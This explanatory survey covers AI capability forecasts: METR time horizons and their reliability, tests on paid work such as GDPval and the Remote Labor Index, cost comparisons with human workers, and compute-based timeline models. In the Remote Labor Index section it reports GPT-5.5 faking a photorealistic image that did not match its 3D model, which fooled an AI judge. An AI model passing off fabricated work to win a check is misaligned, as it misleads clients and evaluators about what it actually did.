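Projected dates for reaching a work-year horizon range from early 2028 to late 2031, depending on the doubling time and the success rate. Uncertainty about the starting point widens the range. The 50% horizon would reach a work-year in September 2027 if its true value in March 2026 was 55 hours and the fast trend continues, or in October 2030 if it was 8.5 hours and the slow trend applies.

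The fast trend reaches a 40-hour week in August 2026 and the slow one in late December, so the length of about a week reported in November falls between them. This is only a rough check, because the new tasks differ from the old ones. If the length was 40 hours in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-year in the summer of 2028.

People who extended the slower trend seem to have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast, made before Opus 4.6 came out, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

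### How reliable the long horizons are

To measure a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that were too hard for the models. None of the tasks in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

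With so few hard tasks, the choice of curve also has more effect on the estimates. AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can only fit these failures by sloping more gently, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

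A handful of tasks can have an even larger effect. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop comes from a few problems about optimizing machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, which could have exposed it to the answers.

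Human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

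Errors of this size have only a small effect on forecast dates. If the true horizon is 40% shorter than METR's estimate, the fast trend reaches any given length less than three months later. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it affects every remaining doubling.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to take any smooth shape. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of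 the growth in their time horizons in those years probably overstates how much they improved. But the time horizon's doubling time then fell from about six months between GPT-4 and o1 to about three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The more recent doublings are more impressive because they were faster and came in the harder range. Nobody knows how difficulty rises between tasks that take people a work-week and those that take a work-year.

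### From long tasks to whole jobs

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He criticizes METR for basing its human times on a small, biased sample of people and for using unrealistic tasks. A computer program has to be able to score every task. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

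The objection to METR's sample of contractors is the weaker of the two. If the contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every time horizon would need to be halved, and AI would reach any given horizon one doubling time later. The doubling time would stay the same unless the bias differed between short and long tasks.

The criticism of the tasks is more serious, and METR largely agrees with it. Its original study found that AI did worse on messier tasks. In later work, AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

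The November report added tasks that test judgment, and people still do better on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers to use, and staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

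#### Success on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to report how well their systems do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

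Applying METR's formula to those figures, with the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's trend, but started much lower. By the same rough calculation, the 80% horizon barely rose, from about 13 minutes to 16. Fitting a curve to only two points makes these estimates uncertain, especially for tasks far shorter than either range.

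The investor Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he extrapolates from METR's chart using a capabilities index, a score that combines many benchmarks, he gets roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI. These horizons are 41 and 33 times as long as those on real work.

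Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task and lack the background that a company's own staff would have. Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster, but this would still leave AI three or four times worse on real work than the chart implies. Researchers may also give AI harder problems as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement.

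If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI's performance on real work would trail its test results by five doublings, or about a year and a half on the fast trend and three years on the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case dates based on METR's chart would be too early by a growing margin.

#### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance. An employer wouldn't keep someone who failed at half their tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos could do most of METR's tasks only by the 50% standard, and that it had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

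METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%, the formula gives a 99% horizon of just under four minutes. Raising that to 16 hours would take eight doublings, or a little over two years on the fast trend and nearly five on the slow one. If METR is right that the trends match, requiring near-perfect work would therefore delay automation by years rather than decades. But AI models sometimes fail easy tasks, which suggests that the curve may overestimate their success rate on very short tasks. An AI that fails one trivial task in fifty has no 99% horizon, because it doesn't reach 99% success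 at any task length.

Some jobs don't need that much reliability. A programmer can often test the AI's code and ask for another attempt if it doesn't work, so an AI that fails on half of its attempts is a nuisance but still useful. An unreliable AI is much less useful when checking its work takes as long as doing the work.

#### Which horizon equals a job

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, even though many people work eight-hour days. METR's tasks are self-contained so that people and AI start on equal terms, which means they don't test knowledge built up on the job. For example, an accountant who keeps a client's books remembers why the client changed suppliers three years ago and which of its managers tend to send figures late. She rarely spends months on one connected task, and an audit might take her a few weeks, but an AI with a horizon of a work-month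 might still lack the knowledge needed to replace her.

AI also does unusually well at software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a thousandth of its horizon in software and grows at the same rate, that field is ten doublings behind, or about three years on the fast trend and six on the slow one. Forecasts based on software therefore need to be checked against tests on other kinds of paid work.

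Any forecast based on time horizons has to assume a horizon at which AI can automate a job, as the AI Futures Project does for its Automated Coder. No experiment has established what that horizon is.

### Whether the trend will bend

Some forecasters expect the length of tasks that AI can complete to start growing faster than exponentially. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the reasoning in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Once an AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks that take weeks, it should be able to do tasks that take months too, so later doublings should come more easily. A reader replied that people don't work this way, since being able to build a large feature over several weeks doesn't make a junior developer ready to direct a project with a million lines of code for years.

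The discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how success rates fall for AI and for people as tasks get longer. If AI's success rate falls no faster than people's, there may be no task length at which people start to outperform AI, and a horizon measured against human performance could become infinite on a definite date. The argument depends on the slopes of the fitted curves, which are among the noisiest numbers in METR's data.

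There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Recent gains in coding and math owe a lot to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and a computer checks its answers. This is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as it does in many of the longest tasks. Todd adds that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train Mythos, which would have made some progress arrive earlier without changing the long-run rate.

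METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. METR has seen no sign of the slowdown that would justify an S-shaped trend. Such a slowdown would also be hard to predict, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

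In the spring of 2026, before METR had published its result for Mythos, Todd suggested comparing that result with Anthropic's own capabilities index. The index implied an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would have been six months of progress in two months. METR later measured a horizon about half as long. That was still roughly three times the horizon of Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, so growth was fast.

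## Tests of AI on paid work across occupations

METR's tasks mostly involve software. Three research teams have tested AI on a much wider range of jobs, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, launched in April 2026, matched or beat experienced professionals on 85% of tasks from 44 occupations. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model produced acceptable work on 6% of real freelance projects.

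### Matching a professional's work

The 85% comes from *GDPval*, a test built by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025). They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, usually five. To identify mainly digital occupations, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides every occupation into tasks. An AI model labeled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by their importance, frequency and relevance. The 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, film editors and registered nurses. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

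Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Most tasks come with reference files. The published results use a public set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each takes a professional 6.7 hours on average.

Graders from the same occupation rank unlabeled versions by the professional and the AI, which takes over an hour per comparison. The AI passes if a grader thinks its work is at least as good as the professional's. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, since Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Graders also agree with each other only 71% of the time.

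In the first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. GPT-5 scored about 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. When graders preferred the human version, the most common reason was that the AI had not fully followed the instructions. About seven months later, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Newer models don't seem to have scores of this kind. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it reported results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA compares models with each other and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*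 with 1,866. The ratings show that models are still improving at these tasks, but nobody can convert them into a score like GPT-5.5's 84.9% because they include no human professionals.

### Finishing a whole project

Each GDPval task is a single, carefully specified request. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects instead. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, which cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

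An AI agent gets a project's brief and input files and has to deliver the finished work. One project is to make a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and realistic images. Another is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The AI's work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does and be acceptable to a reasonable client. Evaluators spend 11 minutes on average and agree 94% of the time. Agreeing is easier when nearly all the AI's work fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as that work improves.

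At first, AI agents failed nearly every project. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly finished the cheaper projects. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes.

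In the newest scores, from July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Some of the improvement comes from a better setup. Agents now get a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent critiques the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human scores for older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which AI judges aren't good at. AI-graded scores for new models therefore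 deserve some suspicion.

### Gradual or sudden improvement

MIT's FutureTech research group has run the broadest of these tests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) began with all 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and used GPT-4 to estimate which ones a language model could speed up by at least 10%. That left 11,768 tasks, of which they have tested 6,648 so far.

For each task, GPT-5 wrote six realistic examples of about 150 words containing all the necessary information. The researchers gave one or two of these to five AI models, which each answered in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without being told that AI had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8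 matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better.

Across 41 models and more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These averages include some old and small models. Results ranged only from 50% in law to 69% in installation and repair. For repairers, the test covered written tasks but not the repairs themselves.

Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI takes over tasks suddenly or gradually. If AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, each new model moves the drop to longer tasks, and workers who do those tasks see AI go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. The researchers call this a crashing wave. If the success rate declines only gently with length, each new model gets somewhat better at tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

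The researchers found a rising tide, with newer models improving by similar amounts on short and long tasks. When a task took people ten times as long, the models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower. In METR's original data, the success rate falls four times as steeply with task length. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length probably can't explain the difference, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. The researchers suspect that the kind of task matters more, since one bug can stop a program from working, while a memo with a weak paragraph is often still usable.

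The other tests give mixed evidence on whether AI does worse on longer tasks. Success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, but models do best on GDPval tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Time horizons may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do jobs outside software.

#### The projection for 2030

On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success therefore grew by just over half in 15 months, from 1.5:1 to 2.3:1. Mertens and colleagues assume that the odds keep growing by the same factor every 15 months. Four more such increases would bring the success rate to about 93% by the autumn of 2030. Using the full data, the researchers project success rates by 2030 of 88% to 97% for work that is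 just good enough to use, depending on the length of the task, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average employee's.

The researchers describe their projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. That may be too cautious, since the newest models they studied came out in August 2025 and performance on the other two tests has improved much faster since then. Between the first results and the newest, the best model's odds of success grew about sixfold on GDPval and sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index, each within a year. Better setups explain some of this growth. Companies can also train models for a particular test. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that doing this with an experimental version of GPT-5 improved its performance on GDPval.

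### Why the same model can score 85% and 6%

| Test | What AI has to do | Who judges | Pass mark | Early score | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A single task, with files supplied | Professionals in the same occupation | As good as an experienced professional's version | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | Three trained evaluators | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a reasonable client | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
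| MIT FutureTech | A written answer of up to 700 words | A worker with experience in the occupation | Usable without edits | About 60% (best models, mid-2024) | About 70% (best models, late 2025) |

Longer projects don't fail more often than shorter ones, though they presumably have more parts. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for GPT-5.5's two scores, which is that a project has many parts and failing at one can ruin the whole. Under that explanation, if a project had 17 independent parts and the AI succeeded at each 85% of the time, it would finish about 6% of projects.

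The type of work probably matters more. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and animation, where the AI has to operate specialized software and check how the result looks or sounds. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the index, describe GDPval's tasks as closer to writing, web searches and administrative work. AI's early successes on the index were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data visualization.

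The choice of pass mark can also make a large difference. When GPT-5 lost a GDPval comparison, other experts rated its work. They judged 29% of the losing work to be bad or worse, and most of the rest to be acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If all work not rated bad or worse counts as usable, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable, though only 39% matched the professional's. The forecast date for AI doing "acceptable" work could therefore be years earlier than the date for it outperforming people, even among forecasters who agree about what AI can do.

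All three tests also give the AI most of the information it needs. At work, finding out what the client wants and where the figures are is often a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even very high scores on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could automate whole professions.

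To get closer to ordinary work, the research group Epoch AI gave AI models the regular tasks of its own staff, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context themselves. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average in the newer test. The score is the share of the grading criteria they met, so it doesn't mean they could finish 65% of the tasks unaided.

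AI is also improving at work that spans several business applications. On AutomationBench, which tests this, GPT-5.6 scored 18.1% and GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored 41.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### How much of a nurse's job the tests cover

GDPval's public tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%. If the 1,470 are all the tasks of GDPval's 44 occupations, the average occupation has about 33, of which the public set covers about five. GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks presumably covers more.

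Suppose a registered nurse's job just meets the rule that 60% of it must be digital. An AI that matched her on 85% of the digital tasks would match her on 51% of the job (0.85 × 0.60), which would barely count as "most" of her work under OpenAI's charter. But the 60% is not a share of her hours, and she may well spend more than 40% of a shift on physical work.

Even 51% is a high estimate, because GDPval leaves out digital work that depends on personal data, specialized software, unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. On a hospital ward, that could include updating patient records, handing over to the next shift and explaining a delay to a family. If a third of her digital tasks fall into these categories and the AI can't do them, its share of the job drops to 34%.

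None of the tests measures accountability either. A nurse who signs for a wrong dose has to answer for it. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing GDPval work, or a little under 2% of all its GDPval work, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That rate might be tolerable in first drafts of staff rotas, but not in care plans that nobody checks.

The same problem applies to the whole economy. About 63% of O\*NET tasks passed the MIT team's screen. If AI succeeded at the projected rate of 88% to 97% across those tasks by 2030, it could do 55% to 61% of all listed tasks at a minimally sufficient level. If it also had to outperform the average worker, the range would be 49% to 57%. So whether AI meets OpenAI's definition by 2030 could depend on how one counts "most". This calculation also favors AI, because the great majority of the tasks that passed the screen include some work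 that isn't text. It gives every task equal weight, regardless of wages. To count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI must do the other 37% of tasks too, and we can infer little from progress on text about when that will happen.

### What AI costs compared with a worker

Most definitions of human-level AI include a limit on its cost, and by the simplest measure AI is already far cheaper than people. The average GDPval task costs $361 in wages. GPT-5 did it for less than a dollar, which is 474 times cheaper, and worked about 90 times faster.

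But someone has to check the work, and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected cost of trying AI once and then falling back on a person:

cost = m + r + (1 − w) × h

Here m is the cost of running the model, r is the cost of checking its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and h is the cost of a person doing the task. An expert took 109 minutes on average to check the work, which costs $86. With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the total comes to about $307, so the 474-fold saving shrinks to a factor of 1.18. Letting the model try repeatedly before a person takes over raises the factor to 1.63. GPT-4o succeeded so rarely that using it cost more than having a person do the task.

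With GPT-5.5's success rate and the same costs for running and checking, the total would fall to about $141, or 2.6 times cheaper than a person. Even a model that never failed would be only about four times cheaper if an expert still checked everything. A newer model probably costs a different amount to run, but that cost would have to rise a great deal to match the $86 spent on checking.

These estimates leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which in some jobs could eliminate the savings. They also probably understate the cost of human work, because they use median wages, which are likely too low for experts this experienced, and assume that nobody needs to check a person's work. The MIT study does not estimate the cost of putting AI into use.

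AI has less of a price advantage on whole projects. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and other models up to $50. The projects are worth $633 on average and Fable 5 finishes 15.8% of them, so trying it before hiring a freelancer saves about $100 per project in freelancers' fees (less if it mostly succeeds on the cheaper ones). A client would lose money if the average attempt cost more than $100, even before paying for someone to check the work. Most attempts cost less than the $150 cap, but the Center hasn't published the average.

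The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a definition under which AI can cost five times as much as a person, so price is unlikely to be the obstacle in the kind of work GDPval covers. HLMI requires AI to be cheaper than human workers and to work unaided, so a system that needs an expert to check everything wouldn't qualify, even if it cost very little to run.

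## Mathematical models that derive dates from trends

Tests on paid work measure what AI can do at the time of the test. To turn the results into a date, a forecaster also needs assumptions about how good AI must become and how fast it is improving. A mathematical model makes both assumptions explicit. It can also include the help AI gives its developers, which a straight trend line leaves out.

### Biological anchors

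Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early model in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, her term for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated computing power as the main obstacle, so she estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and when someone could pay for it.

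Forecasters count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Cotra estimated how many FLOP transformative AI would need by asking how much computation went into producing the human brain. That question has several reasonable answers, so she weighted six of them, which she called biological anchors. The table follows Epoch AI's guide to her report.

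| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain that needs seconds or minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with minutes to days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with weeks to decades per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
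| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A network learning to finish sentences might need a few seconds of text, while one learning to run a company might need years. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report. She assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

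Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

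### Letting AI speed up research

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates, regardless of what AI can do. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept her estimates of the computation needed but made progress depend on research effort, using equations from growth economics. In his model, AI adds to that effort by taking over research tasks, and developers spend more as AI becomes more valuable. These changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

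Davidson was mostly interested in how long the last stage would take. He defined it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

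His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible. In a rough calculation that leaves out any help from AI, effective compute grows a little over threefold a year, so going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes eight years. Treating human investment more carefully lengthens that to 12 years, and adding AI's help then shortens it to five.

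Davidson then ran the model with many random combinations of plausible inputs. The median run took about three years. One run in ten took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than 12 years.

The length of this stage matters for safeguards because it is roughly how much warning people would get. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which would be hard to overlook. But Davidson's milestones describe what companies could readily automate rather than what they have automated, so the effects could become visible too late to give governments the warning they need.

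If powerful AI arrives early, the last stage will probably also be short. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson assumes a median of 10³⁶ FLOP for the computation needed for full automation, and gives a 25% chance that the last stage takes less than a year. With a median of 10³¹ FLOP, he would raise that chance to 40%.

### The assumption that failed

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with later data. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. But they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to rise about 30% a year when it actually rose about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

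Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly test improvements on a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy problem. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

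The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, giving a date of 2041, but 11 years at 10.7-fold, giving 2031. By comparison, a tenfold error in the computation needed moves the date by less than two years at either rate. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to more demanding anchors.

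Critics of the biological anchors model mostly attacked the anchors, which do look strange, but Alexander finds that they made little difference. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem by arguing that the whole model depended on one or two numbers. He thought the crucial one was the falling price of computation, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

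When the analyst John Crox put updated growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. Well before that, Cotra (2022) had revised her own forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had decided that less capable AI could be transformative, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that the field was moving faster than she had expected.

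### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model also tracks effective compute, but it describes the work inside an AI company in much more detail. The forecasters first supply their own projections of the leading company's computing power and human workforce. The company divides its computing power between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders. The simulation then goes around a loop:

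1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and people move to the tasks that are left. One kind of coding can barely substitute for another, so the tasks AI can't do hold up the rest.
2. Coders build experiments, which need computing power to run. Extra coding labor therefore helps less and less unless computing power grows too.
3. Research taste multiplies the value of the experiments. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each human researcher once its taste is better than theirs.
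4. The research makes algorithms more efficient, though improvements become harder to find.
5. Better algorithms and more computing power produce a more capable AI, which can do more of the coding and choose better experiments.

Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists often write this as:

growth rate of efficiency = research effort / S^β

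Here S is the efficiency of the algorithms and β sets how fast the work gets harder. If β is 0.5, algorithms that are 100 times more efficient need ten times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Progress accelerates if AI adds to research effort faster than that. With the parameters Eli Lifland chose for the original version, there was a 38% chance that improvements in AI's research taste would be enough to keep progress accelerating, even without more computing power.

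Each forecaster gives a range of values for the uncertain parameters. The computer draws a value from each range, runs the simulation, and records when AI reaches four milestones: Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Repeating this many times produces a probability distribution for the date of each milestone.

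The authors then adjust the results by judgment, sometimes by a lot. With Lifland's original parameters, the median run took five years to get from AC to superintelligence, but his own estimate was two years and Daniel Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. They expected faster progress partly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing hardware.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project slowed this stage in its model by adding the time it takes to train a new AI after researchers find a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, also set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his runs, because real research probably has slow steps that the model doesn't include.

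### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To give a date for AC, the model requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to qualify. The authors now estimate this in three ways.

Their original method used METR's time horizons. They chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need and worked out how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. They now trust this method less because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and forecasters disagree about whether growth in horizons will speed up.

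Another method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The authors extend that relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but the authors expect a slowdown and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

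The authors give the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. They enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates when AC will arrive. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the level that would amount to AC is much clearer.

The table gives each author's overall forecast for AC from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026.

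| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three agree much more closely on how early AC could come than on how late. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, their medians are 26 months apart, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Someone preparing safeguards for an early arrival would therefore plan for nearly the same date whichever of the three they used.

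They disagree mostly because they trust the model to different degrees. Kokotajlo stays close to its output. Halstead thought its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with the group's previous model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He thinks his own median of 2030 now looks better.

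### The uplift calculation

The authors also published a version of the uplift method with only three parameters, which anyone can work through by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. The authors assume that this quantity grows exponentially:

months until AC = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

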